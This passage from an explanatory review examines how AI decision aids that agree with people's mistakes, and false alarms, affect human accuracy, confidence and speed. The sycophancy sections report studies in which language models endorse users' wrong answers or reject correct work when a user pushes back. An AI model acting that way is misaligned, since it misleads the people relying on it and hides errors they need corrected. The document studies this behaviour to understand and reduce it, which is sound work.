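It is unclear why false alarms misled these radiologists but not the mammography readers. The label "Abnormal" is more forceful than a score of 35 out of 100, which may be part of the reason. Experience may also matter. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers judged brain scans on which an AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms. The marks reduced the share of these scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The mammography readers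 had a median of 14 years' experience, while the chest radiologists had between one and 14 years.

### Why the rankings conflict

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. If the measure is trust, people's ratings may depend on the possible consequences of an error. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* asked people to rate an AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. In one experiment, 33 participants gave it an average of 95.1 points out of 100 when it was perfect, 78.8 when it raised false alarms, and 65.3 when it missed people. The average for misses was 38.3 when the person was on the tracks close to the train and 80.1 when the person was far away and off the tracks. The instructions had explained that the AI could not judge danger. When the analysis was limited to positions off the tracks, participants rated misses below false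 alarms only if the person was close to the train.

These participants were auditing the AI rather than using it, and could see every mistake. Their ratings show which errors people find alarming, but people may be most likely to correct those errors. In slides for the National Academies, Christopher Wickens distinguishes trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behaviour, and warns that the correlation between them is often low. Skitka's students, for example, underestimated their aid but still followed its false instructions.

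The harms rank differently when measured by speed. False alarms slowed Dixon's students, and missing advice slowed the participants in the process-control study. AuntMinnie reports that mammogram readers took a median of 25 seconds on a case with no AI prompts and 34 seconds on one with four or more. False reassurance looks like a benefit by this measure, because the students in the rotation experiment finished sooner after it, but the measure doesn't count wrong answers.

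A fairer ranking would use expected harm, which is how often an error happens, multiplied by the chance that it goes uncorrected and by the damage it does when uncorrected. That chance should again be measured as the increase over how often people would have been wrong without the system.

The chest X-ray results show how much the first factor matters. Bernstein and colleagues cite typical AI error rates of 13% for abnormal chest X-rays and 11% for normal ones. Suppose that a wrong "Normal" label makes radiologists miss an extra 30.3% of the cancers it covers, and a wrong "Abnormal" label makes them order unnecessary scans for an extra 34.6% of healthy patients, as in the session with the largest effects. For 1,000 patients, the results would be:

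| | 10 patients have cancer | 500 patients have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a wrong "Normal" label | 1.3 | 65 |
| Extra cancers that radiologists miss | 0.4 | 20 |
| Healthy patients with a wrong "Abnormal" label | 109 | 55 |
| Extra unnecessary scans | 38 | 19 |

If half the patients have cancer, as in the experiment, wrong approvals do more harm as long as missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. If only 1% have cancer, missing one has to be nearly 100 times as bad. Many people would say it is, but the answer depends on a judgment about how much worse a missed cancer is, which no experiment on radiologists can settle. The effects might also be different in a clinic, since the researchers measured them on a handful of images they chose for the test.

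The calculation also leaves out the cry wolf effect. It counts the unnecessary scan after a false alarm, but not the harm done when radiologists give less attention to later, correct alarms. Dixon's results suggest that this can be the greater harm when false alarms are common. Silence also does hidden harm, since an undiscovered miss, like an undetected false reassurance, can let people's reliance on the system keep growing.

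None of these experiments measures false reassurance against silence and false alarms. A study that did so would have people commit to an answer and then randomly give them explicit approval, silence from a system they know is checking, a warning, or no check at all. Comparing approval with silence on wrong answers would show whether approval does more harm once a person has decided. The group with no check would be the baseline, and warnings about right answers would show the harm of false alarms on the same scale. The researchers would also have to vary how often each error occurs, because people who expect a mistake are much better at catching it.

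## How often a system repeats the person's own mistake

How often Sarah's scanner gives false reassurance depends on both how many bottles it misreads and which drugs it confuses. A more accurate scanner could be worse for her if the few drugs it confuses are the ones she confuses. The danger depends on error correlation, the degree to which the system makes the same mistakes as the person on the same cases.

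### What agreement is worth

Three numbers determine how far people can trust a system that agrees with them: how often the person is right (h), how often the system confirms a right answer (a), and how often it confirms a wrong one (c). In a share h × a of all decisions, the person is right and the system agrees. In a share (1 − h) × c, the person is wrong and the system agrees anyway. These two shares make up all the cases of agreement, so the chance that the person is wrong when the system agrees is:

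(1 − h)c ÷ (ha + (1 − h)c)

Suppose the person is right 80% of the time and the system confirms 90% of right answers. In 1,000 decisions, it will confirm 720 of the 800 right answers. The rest depends on c:

| c | Wrong answers confirmed (of 200) | Total agreements | Chance of error when the system agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 5 | 725 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 740 | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 60 | 780 | 7.7% |
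| 0.9 | 180 | 900 | 20% |

The first row describes a system whose errors are independent of the person's. If a question has five possible answers and the system is wrong 10% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the four wrong answers, it will repeat 2.5% of the person's mistakes. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the same system would repeat 10% of the person's mistakes, as in the second row. In the last row, the system confirms wrong answers at the same rate as right ones. The chance of error after agreement is then 20%, the same as the person's unaided error rate, so agreement doesn't help them judge whether they are right.

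The best of these systems agrees with the user 72.5% of the time, and the useless one agrees 90% of the time. A user who takes agreement as a sign of quality would therefore prefer the useless one.

We can estimate these numbers for real systems from the experiments described earlier, in which doctors reconsidered their diagnoses after seeing an AI's. In the melanoma experiment, 34% of the clinicians' first diagnoses were wrong. The AI confirmed 85% of the right diagnoses and 29% of the wrong ones, so 15% of the diagnoses it confirmed were wrong. In the ear infection experiment, 50% of the first diagnoses were wrong. The AI confirmed 64% of the right ones and 44% of the wrong ones, so 41% of the diagnoses it confirmed were still wrong.

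### Unrelated errors and shared ones

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that an imperfect adviser still makes people safer as long as its errors are unrelated to theirs. The paper disputes a benchmark that judged AI models unsafe for laboratories because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI independently notices 70%, both will miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3). For a tired researcher who notices only half, adding the AI cuts the share of missed hazards from 50% to 15%. Radpour argues that the errors will mostly be unrelated because a language model doesn't get tired, develop tunnel vision in an emergency, or become used to unsafe habits after months of routine work.

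The calculation assumes that the AI is no more likely to miss the hazards the researcher misses than other hazards. If it misses 60% of the researcher's misses, the two together miss 12% of all hazards, which is still better than the 20% the researcher misses alone. But the calculation also assumes that the researcher remains as careful as before, as did the earlier one for Sarah's pharmacy. If the AI's presence makes the researcher notice only half of the hazards, and the AI misses 60% of the rest, the two together miss 30%, more than the researcher would have missed alone. Radpour calls correlated errors "the most dangerous regime", but expects them to be uncommon when the AI only advises or audits.

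That is more plausible for lapses of attention than for mistakes caused by the case itself. If Sarah picked up the wrong bottle because she was tired, her tiredness has no effect on the camera. But if she confused two drugs because both are small, round and white, the camera may confuse them for the same reason. The melanoma results suggest that such look-alike cases matter. The AI was wrong about 15% of the lesions that clinicians had diagnosed correctly but 29% of those they had misdiagnosed. If the errors had been unrelated, the two rates would have been about the same. In the ear infection experiment the rates were closer, at 36% and 44%, so the correlation between errors varies by task.

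Shared information is another cause. A doctor and an AI that both read the wrong weight in a patient's record may calculate the same wrong dose, however different their reasoning. The third cause is that people often tell a chatbot their answer when they ask it to check their work, and the chatbot may then repeat their mistake. Sarah's scanner doesn't have this problem because she doesn't tell it which drug she thinks she put in the bottle.

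### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. It raises c even on questions that the model could answer correctly. Suppose that a model that hasn't seen the user's answers would get 90% of the user's missed questions right and repeat the user's mistake on 2.5% by coincidence. If seeing the user's wrong answer makes the model adopt it on 30% of the questions it would have got right, c rises to 0.025 + 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.3. In the example above, that would increase the chance of error after agreement from 0.7% to nearly 8%.

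Measurements of c vary widely. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the lowest. It tested 13 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, on engineering problems about trusses (frameworks of connected bars). Each test presented a generated student solution containing a single error and asked, "Is my work correct?" In 2,795 tests, the models called the flawed work correct only 30 times, or about 1%. This is a best case, because the solutions were neatly typed, divided into numbered steps and accompanied by diagrams, and the question gave no hint of what the student believed.

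The models did worse when a student expressed a wrong belief. In another test, the solution was correct, but the student insisted it was wrong and claimed that friends, a professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. A model that agreed would falsely reassure the student that the doubt was justified. On problems the models had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution 1.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5%, and GLM-5.3-Flash 50%. Some of this may have been reasonable caution, since a professor's disagreement is evidence. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't test correct work with a neutral question, so we don't know how often the models would have rejected it without pressure.

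*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, acting as tutors, accepted a student's misconception under pressure in about 14% of cases. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which users simply stated a wrong answer as their opinion, and models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average.

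These rates aren't directly comparable, because researchers choose different questions to count. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly even after the researchers swap the options. This separates sycophancy from ignorance but excludes cases where the model would have made the user's mistake anyway, so the rate can be lower than c. Sycophancy on these questions was more common when the user gave the wrong opinion over several rounds of conversation than when they gave it once.

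In a test, an error that a researcher invented may be easier for a model to reject than one that people find convincing. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes a more realistic test with probability problems, in which the user suggests a wrong answer that reflects a typical human bias.

Sycophancy probably adds most to c on hard questions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs the model's confidence in that answer. Uncertain answers should therefore be the easiest to change. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, 56.1% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's changed to the user's wrong answer. If people also make most of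 their mistakes on hard questions, they will get the least independent check on the questions where they are most likely to need it.

A common explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on human approval, and people approve of agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an objective AI 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. But sycophancy can also arise without any reward for pleasing people. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on examples in which users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems and the assistant confirmed them. The model learned to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones.

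### What sycophancy does to confidence and accuracy

Batista and Griffiths show how agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone is trying to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 and guesses "numbers that increase by two". They tell a chatbot, which offers 8-10-12 as another example. If the chatbot had picked at random from all the sequences that obey the true rule, this would be good evidence for the guess, since few random sequences would fit it. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fits the guess, the example is no evidence that the guess is right. A person who doesn't realise this will become more confident with every example. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average probability many such people give each hypothesis doesn't change. This is like the last row of the table, where the system confirms right and wrong answers equally often.

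They tested the idea on 557 people, who had three rounds to find the rule with a chatbot's help. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. The chatbot's instructions varied between groups:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |
| Chose examples that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
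| Chose examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Gave random examples that obeyed the rule | 29.5% |

The default chatbot also raised participants' confidence about as much as the one instructed to confirm their guesses. But nobody worked without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the default one made people worse at the task or merely failed to help them. Surprisingly, random examples worked twice as well as contradictory ones, so avoiding confirmation can't be the whole explanation.

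*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a comparison without AI, and its results are much more encouraging. Each of the 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing savings between investments or estimating a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either straight away, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

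The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. All 102 other models the researchers tested also raised more supporting considerations than opposing ones. Yet talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the decisions of people with opposite leanings by about a fifth. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and made people more confident. More than 80% of the 249 experts surveyed by Conlon and Schwardmann had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

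The more sycophantic chatbot, which supported the user's leaning with 77% of its considerations, did not significantly narrow the gap compared with no chatbot, but it didn't widen it either. Sycophancy thus seems to have cancelled the benefit of advice without doing additional harm on average. Similarly, in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices who used a less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones than those who used a more sycophantic one.

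The content the chatbots provided may help explain why the two larger experiments had different results. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, more than a third of the considerations opposed the user's leaning, and many conversations included useful facts. In the number task, participants needed examples that could prove them wrong, and the default chatbot may have offered few. A green light in a pharmacy is closer to the number task because it comes with no counterarguments.

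An average improvement can also hide harm to some people. A system with a c of 0.3 challenges 70% of wrong answers, so it can make users more accurate overall while making the other 30% of mistakes harder to correct. Conlon and Schwardmann report the effect for everyone together, not separately for people who started with a wrong answer and heard only support for it.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect a chatbot to be sycophantic discount its support. Participants who used AI at least weekly did move further from their initial leanings than those who used it less. But people can learn how much to discount a system's support only if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, without feedback, people were as likely to be persuaded by a model that had been wrong in the last four trials as by one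 that had been right.

### When several AI advisers agree

Asking more than one AI reduces the risk of false reassurance only if the systems don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose a system agrees with 90% of right decisions (a = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (c = 0.3). In the earlier example, a person whose decision it confirms still has a 7.7% chance of being wrong. If three such systems make their errors independently and all agree with the person, that chance falls to 0.9%. If the systems always give the same answer, it stays at 7.7% however many the person consults.

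*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for the probability that a unanimous panel is right on a yes-or-no question. If each of K independent advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, that probability is 1 ÷ (1 + (q/p)^K). Three advisers who are each right 70% of the time are right 93% of the time when they agree, and five are right 99% of the time. Unanimous mistakes can be more common when the advisers' errors are correlated, and a user who sees only the answers can't tell when a unanimous verdict is wrong.

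Different AI models appear to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. More accurate models may therefore share a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes.

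A model asked the same question repeatedly can also repeat a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, a model's repeated answers were highly consistent in 77% of entries, but 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

People nevertheless find agreement persuasive. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people predicted incomes, reoffending or speed-dating choices with the help of one, three or five AI advisers. Each person judged 50 cases, answering before and after the advice. Every adviser was right 70% of the time. On two of the three tasks, people made more accurate decisions with three advisers than with one. Average accuracy on incomes, for example, rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, but five advisers brought no further improvement on any task.

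People's confidence rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale when all three advisers agreed, and fell by about 0.2 when one dissented. People who started with the right answer kept it only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task, when all three advisers wrongly contradicted them, and 60% to 75% of the time when only two did. These errors resemble false alarms more than false reassurance, because the advisers led people to abandon right answers. But the rise in confidence suggests that a unanimous panel could also make people surer of their own wrong answers.

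*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation closer to false reassurance. In a trivia tournament, 23 experienced players formed teams, agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. The AI teammates helped overall, with accuracy rising from 42.8% for first answers to 81.7% for final ones. Teams that began with a wrong answer rarely failed to adopt a correct one from an AI (3.9% overall). But the failure rate rose to 64.5% when one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other was right.

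The contrast probably exaggerates the effect of confirmation. In about half of all cases, the players had no first answer or weren't confident in it, so they had little reason to resist advice. Teams were also less willing to switch whenever the two AIs disagreed. And a wrong answer given by both the players and an AI is likely to be tempting, so the players might have kept it anyway. Still, the result shows that a correct adviser may help little once another adviser has confirmed the person's wrong answer.

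*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that agreement itself persuades people. The researchers asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw an overall recommendation from GPT-5.1. Some also saw two separate assessments by the same model, one based only on photographs of the car and the other only on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall recommendation was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, which meant that agreement was not evidence that the recommendation was right.

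Showing people that the model's two assessments agreed made them follow correct recommendations more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) and reject wrong ones less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Showing them that the assessments disagreed made almost no difference. Participants hadn't committed to an answer before seeing the advice, so this wasn't false reassurance. But it shows that people can treat agreement as confirmation even when it provides none, and that two assessments from one model can look like two independent opinions.

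## Why agreement speeds decisions, and whether speed causes the errors

Students in the mental rotation experiment gave their final answers sooner after false reassurance (3.3 seconds) than after an accidental warning (4.8 seconds), but the speed may not have caused the mistakes. They may have kept wrong answers because they didn't take the time to look again, in which case slowing them down should help. Or they may have finished early because the approval convinced them they were right, in which case a delay wouldn't correct their answers.

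### How a decision builds up

Psychologists often explain quick choices with evidence accumulation models, in which a person gathers evidence for each possible answer until the total for one of them reaches the threshold they need to act. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, explain why this creates a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Random errors in perception or memory easily mislead a person who decides on little evidence, but they tend to average out if the person gathers more.

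In one common version, the linear ballistic accumulator, the possible answers race each other. Each has a starting point and gains evidence at a steady rate, and the first to reach the threshold wins:

decision time = (threshold − starting point) ÷ rate

Response time also includes the time it takes to see the picture and press a button. Starting points and rates vary randomly from one decision to the next, so even careful people sometimes make mistakes.

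Suppose Sarah has filled a bottle with the wrong drug and is deciding whether to accept or reject it. Her threshold is 100 points of evidence. "Accept" starts at 30 points, because she believes she filled the bottle correctly, and gains 20 points a second. "Reject" starts at only 20 but gains 25 points a second, because the pills look wrong. She therefore rejects the bottle after 3.2 seconds, just before "accept" would have reached the threshold. A wrong green light could change the outcome in four ways:

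| Effect of the green light | Time for "accept" | Time for "reject" | Decision | Decision if the threshold were twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 s | 3.2 s | Reject | Reject |
| "Accept" starts at 50 points | 2.5 s | 3.2 s | Accept | Reject |
| "Accept" gains 28 points a second | 2.5 s | 3.2 s | Accept | Accept |
| The threshold falls to 60 points | 1.5 s | 1.6 s | Accept | Reject |
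| "Reject" gains only 20 points a second | 3.5 s | 4.0 s | Accept | Accept |

If agreement moves the starting point, mistakes should be concentrated among the fastest decisions, because these rest on the least evidence, and people who demand more evidence should avoid many of them. If agreement instead lowers the threshold for deciding, right and wrong decisions both become faster and a small initial preference can settle the matter, so more caution would help in this case too.

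If agreement adds evidence at a steady rate, its effect keeps growing for as long as the person thinks. Mistakes should then occur among slow decisions as well as fast ones, and a higher threshold won't prevent them. Agreement could also slow the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer, as in the last row. Sarah then accepts the wrong bottle slightly later than she would otherwise have rejected it, so hurrying isn't the cause of her mistake.

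These predictions assume that Sarah keeps looking at the same evidence. A delay could help in all four cases if she used it to read the imprint on the pills, because evidence for "reject" would then build up faster.

### Advice that holds back the opposite answer

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, fitted this kind of model to decisions about simulated air traffic. Twenty-four people each judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft, with eight seconds to decide whether the two would pass too close to each other. In half the trials, an automated aid displayed its own answer beside the aircraft. It was right 90% of the time. The researchers compared these trials with similar ones in which people had no aid:

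| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the aid was right | 89% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the aid was wrong | 89% | 73% |
| Time for correct answers when the aid was right | 2.03 s | 2.08 s |
| Time for correct answers when the aid was wrong | 2.02 s | 2.48 s |

Right advice made people more accurate but no faster. Wrong advice slowed them by almost half a second when they overruled it. In the fitted model, advice mainly slowed the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer. It added only a little evidence for the recommended answer and hardly changed the threshold for deciding. The researchers also tested a version in which advice gave the recommended answer an immediate head start, but the data didn't support it.

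The gap in the rotation experiment may therefore have arisen because accidental warnings slowed students down, not because false reassurance hurried them.

The two tasks have important differences, though. The aid's answer appeared together with the aircraft, so people had not yet committed to an answer of their own. They also had a strong reason not to let the aid decide for them, because the penalty for following wrong advice was nine times the penalty for rejecting right advice. They knew it was much larger, but not the exact figure. And the average times cover only correct answers, so they don't show how long people took when wrong advice misled them, which would be the closest match to false reassurance.

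People may also use an aid differently when it is more reliable. *Inhibitory cognitive control* used an aid about as accurate as the participants. In a similar air traffic task, *Automated decision aids* (2023) compared an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time. Participants mainly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser, but they counted the more reliable aid's advice directly as evidence for the answer it gave. Participants who trusted the aid more did this more.

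A pill scanner that is nearly always right is more like the second aid. Its green light could bring Sarah close to accepting the bottle before she looks at the pills.

### Agreement after a first answer

In *What's the Difference?*, people had already committed to an answer when the advice arrived. The 81 participants each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each, they chose one of three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation, which agreed with them in four cases and argued for another diagnosis in the other four. Finally, they chose a diagnosis again and gave a new confidence rating. These were the results for all 648 decisions:

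| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average time to final diagnosis | 2.7 s | 6.0 s |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |

The experiment shows that people finish sooner after agreement than after disagreement. It can't show how they respond to false agreement, because the researchers didn't score any diagnosis as right or wrong.

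The study also had no trials without advice, so we can't tell whether agreement sped people up or disagreement slowed them down. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured time. The clock started only after the recording had finished and the three options had reappeared. People who heard their own diagnosis confirmed could decide before the recording ended, then click the same option again. Those who heard a different diagnosis had two answers to compare, and nearly half of them chose a new one. Some very slow decisions also raised the averages. A statistical model better suited to such uneven data put the typical times at 2.6 seconds after agreement and 4.7 seconds after disagreement.

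The recording also included reasons, such as that the symptoms began right after a large meal. Participants whose diagnosis it matched therefore heard new arguments for that diagnosis as well as a second opinion in its favor. In the model, agreement could have added evidence. A green light in a pharmacy comes with no reasons, so its effect might be weaker.

Agreement raised confidence by almost one point, while disagreement barely lowered it, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. But the small drop after disagreement is an average of two opposite changes. People who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

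Someone who gave equal weight to agreement and disagreement could produce a similar pattern. Whenever disagreement badly shook their confidence, they would switch diagnoses, and their next rating would describe their confidence in the new one. The difference remained when the researchers compared only the trials in which people kept their diagnosis, but that comparison leaves out the people whom disagreement affected most. The results show that agreement makes people more confident, but they are weaker evidence that people weigh agreement and disagreement unequally.

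Brain recordings also suggest that disagreement interrupts people. In the second after an AI contradicts someone's judgment of a face, the brain's electrical activity differs from that after agreement, including in signals that neuroscientists associate with detecting conflict and updating expectations. This fits the idea that disagreement creates extra work. But if the AI usually agrees, disagreement is also a surprise, and similar signals follow many kinds of surprising event.

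### When confidence rises without accuracy

Greater confidence would justify a quick decision if people were also more likely to be right. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, measured both confidence and accuracy. They asked 59 trainee teachers to predict the final grades of 25 students with an AI's help. One group saw the AI's prediction before making their own, while the other predicted first, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise. Nobody learned the true grades during the task.

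| | Average confidence (out of 7) | Average error (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI first, agreed with it | 5.93 | 0.80 |
| Saw the AI first, disagreed with it | 5.94 | 0.99 |
| Predicted first, agreed with the AI | 5.68 | 0.80 |
| Predicted first, disagreed with the AI | 5.26 | 0.82 |

Agreement with the AI went with higher confidence but almost no improvement in accuracy among teachers who predicted first, and with better accuracy but no extra confidence among those who saw the AI's prediction first. If this pattern is real, agreement reassures people most when they have already committed to an answer, even if it is little evidence that they are right. However, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance for confidence and was not significant for errors, so this is only weak evidence for the pattern.

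Wang and colleagues also found that, among teachers with the same level of trust in the AI, more confident teachers made larger errors. This seems to support the worry about false reassurance, but confident teachers also tended to trust the AI more, and higher trust went with smaller errors. If we combine the two effects using the published estimates, most of the link between confidence and error disappears. Wang and colleagues didn't report response times, so we don't know from this study whether the more confident teachers also decided faster.

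### What people would do with more time

People who blame haste believe that agreement cuts off a re-check that would have caught the mistake. The rival view is that speed is only a by-product of confidence, and that it is sensible to stop early if agreement is usually right. A formula from Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, helps to separate these possibilities. They use it to describe how people combine what they already believe, what an AI tells them and what they can see for themselves. Applied to Sarah, it looks like this:

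odds that she is right = (initial odds)^γ × (strength of the AI's agreement)^β × (strength of the other evidence)^α

A perfectly rational person gives each part its proper weight, so all three exponents equal 1. γ is greater than 1 in confirmation bias, and β is greater than 1 in anchoring bias, the tendency to stay too close to an answer one has been shown.

Suppose the odds that Sarah has the right bottle start at 4 to 1, and the scanner is nine times as likely to show a green light if she is right as if she is wrong. A green light raises the odds to 36 to 1. She then reads the imprint on the pills, which she would be 50 times as likely to see if the bottle were wrong. The odds fall to 36 ÷ 50, or 0.72 to 1, so she should now think the bottle is probably wrong.

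If β is 2, the odds after she reads the imprint are still 6.5 to 1 in her favour. If γ is 2, they are 2.9 to 1. In both cases she has seen the decisive evidence but given too much weight to something else, so more time may not help her. If she never reads the imprint, the odds stay at 36 to 1 even if she reasons perfectly. Speed could cause the error in this case, because with more time she might have read it.

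But stopping without a second look can also be reasonable, depending on the stakes and on how often agreement is correct. Odds of 36 to 1 mean that about 2.7% of the bottles with a green light are wrong. If another look takes ten seconds and catches half of those mistakes, Sarah spends about 12 minutes re-checking for each mistake she catches. If only 0.7% are wrong, it takes 48 minutes, and if 7.7% are wrong, it takes about four. Twelve minutes is worth spending to stop a dangerous drug from reaching a patient, but it would be a waste for someone sorting holiday photos.

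*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* provides some evidence that stopping early can be sensible. Participants gathered information in steps before choosing a ship, and those who took more steps were generally more accurate. Yet with an automated aid, participants took fewer steps, an average of 15.9 instead of 20.0, and were more accurate. The aid apparently gave them enough information to make up for the steps they skipped.

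This also shows that an aid can shorten decisions compared with having no aid, which did not happen in the air traffic experiment, possibly because the aircraft and their speeds were already on the screen. People looking for the hostile ship had to gather information. Turning a bottle to read the pills is also an extra step, so a green light may save Sarah time.

But an average can hide the harm from skipping steps, because skipping them would matter little in the many cases where the aid is right and could matter a great deal in the few where it is wrong. To show that haste causes errors, researchers have to vary how much time people have and measure how their error rate changes.

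### What happens under time pressure

Rastogi and colleagues studied people who saw an AI's prediction before making their own. They argue that people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it, but stop too soon because adjusting takes effort. This can be a rational way to trade accuracy for time. *What's the Difference?* reports that participants who had 25 seconds disagreed with the AI's wrong predictions more often than those who had only 10. This is good evidence that a lack of time can make people accept wrong advice.

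A second experiment showed that extra time helps more in some cases than in others. Because time is limited in most workplaces, Rastogi and colleagues tested a policy that used the AI's confidence to help set how much time people got for each case. When participants could also see information about that confidence, the policy helped them reject wrong predictions made with low confidence. But overall performance was about the same as under the other policies tested.

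Neither experiment involved false reassurance, because people hadn't yet chosen an answer for the AI to confirm. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) compared advice given before a participant's first answer with advice given after it. Participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a timer set to a recommended 60 seconds per alien.

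The timer made people who saw the AI's advice first more likely to match its answer when that answer was wrong or inferior. With the timer running, they were faster than people who had to answer before seeing the advice, and they accepted more of the AI's poor recommendations. But the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so people who relied on the AI may have gained enough from its good advice to make up for the bad.

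These results suggest that committing to an answer first offers some protection against bad advice when time is short. They don't show whether it protects people from false reassurance, because the researchers counted every answer that matched a poor recommendation, whether the participant had switched to it or had already chosen it. False reassurance could have become more common even if people followed bad advice less often overall.

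In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Once they had worked with a timer, they stayed fast after it was removed. A rush in a pharmacy might therefore make staff check bottles more quickly even after the queue has cleared.

Time pressure can also limit how much people see before they answer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants decided whether the two photos showed the same person. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and made a final decision. Their first answers were right only 65.3% of the time, and they knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

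The system raised participants' accuracy to 78.9%, and it helped most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44% after a two-second look, 45% after five seconds and 31% after ten. The smaller drop after ten seconds suggests that time pressure made the system's errors more harmful, but the effect was not statistically significant, and the system made only two mistakes in each condition, which is too few to be sure either way.

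The photos in this experiment were never shown again, so agreement couldn't have stopped people from rechecking the faces. People were still much more likely to become more confident when the system agreed with them. The share of answers they marked as "definitely" right rose from 34% to 44%, and the share of those answers that were correct rose from 74% to 87%. Agreement can therefore raise confidence without making people skip a check, and some of that extra confidence is justified.

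Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to make false reassurance worse. Earlier research had found, for example, that criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs when they were short of time. So in the pathologists' experiment described earlier, the researchers set a timer for half of the tissue images in each round. Pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure, as expected. But how closely their new answer followed the AI was less strongly linked to how closely the AI's estimate matched their own flawed one. We would expect a stronger link under time pressure if haste were the main reason people keep their mistakes when an AI agrees with them.

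This is the best evidence against the haste explanation, but the weaker link may only mean that people in a hurry follow the AI more often, whether or not it matches their earlier estimate. The link depends on the difference between how often people follow the AI when it matches and when it doesn't. Suppose pathologists without a timer follow 80% of matching estimates and 50% of conflicting ones. If a timer raises these figures to 85% and 70%, the difference shrinks from 30 points to 15, even though the pathologists repeat more of the mistakes they share with the AI.

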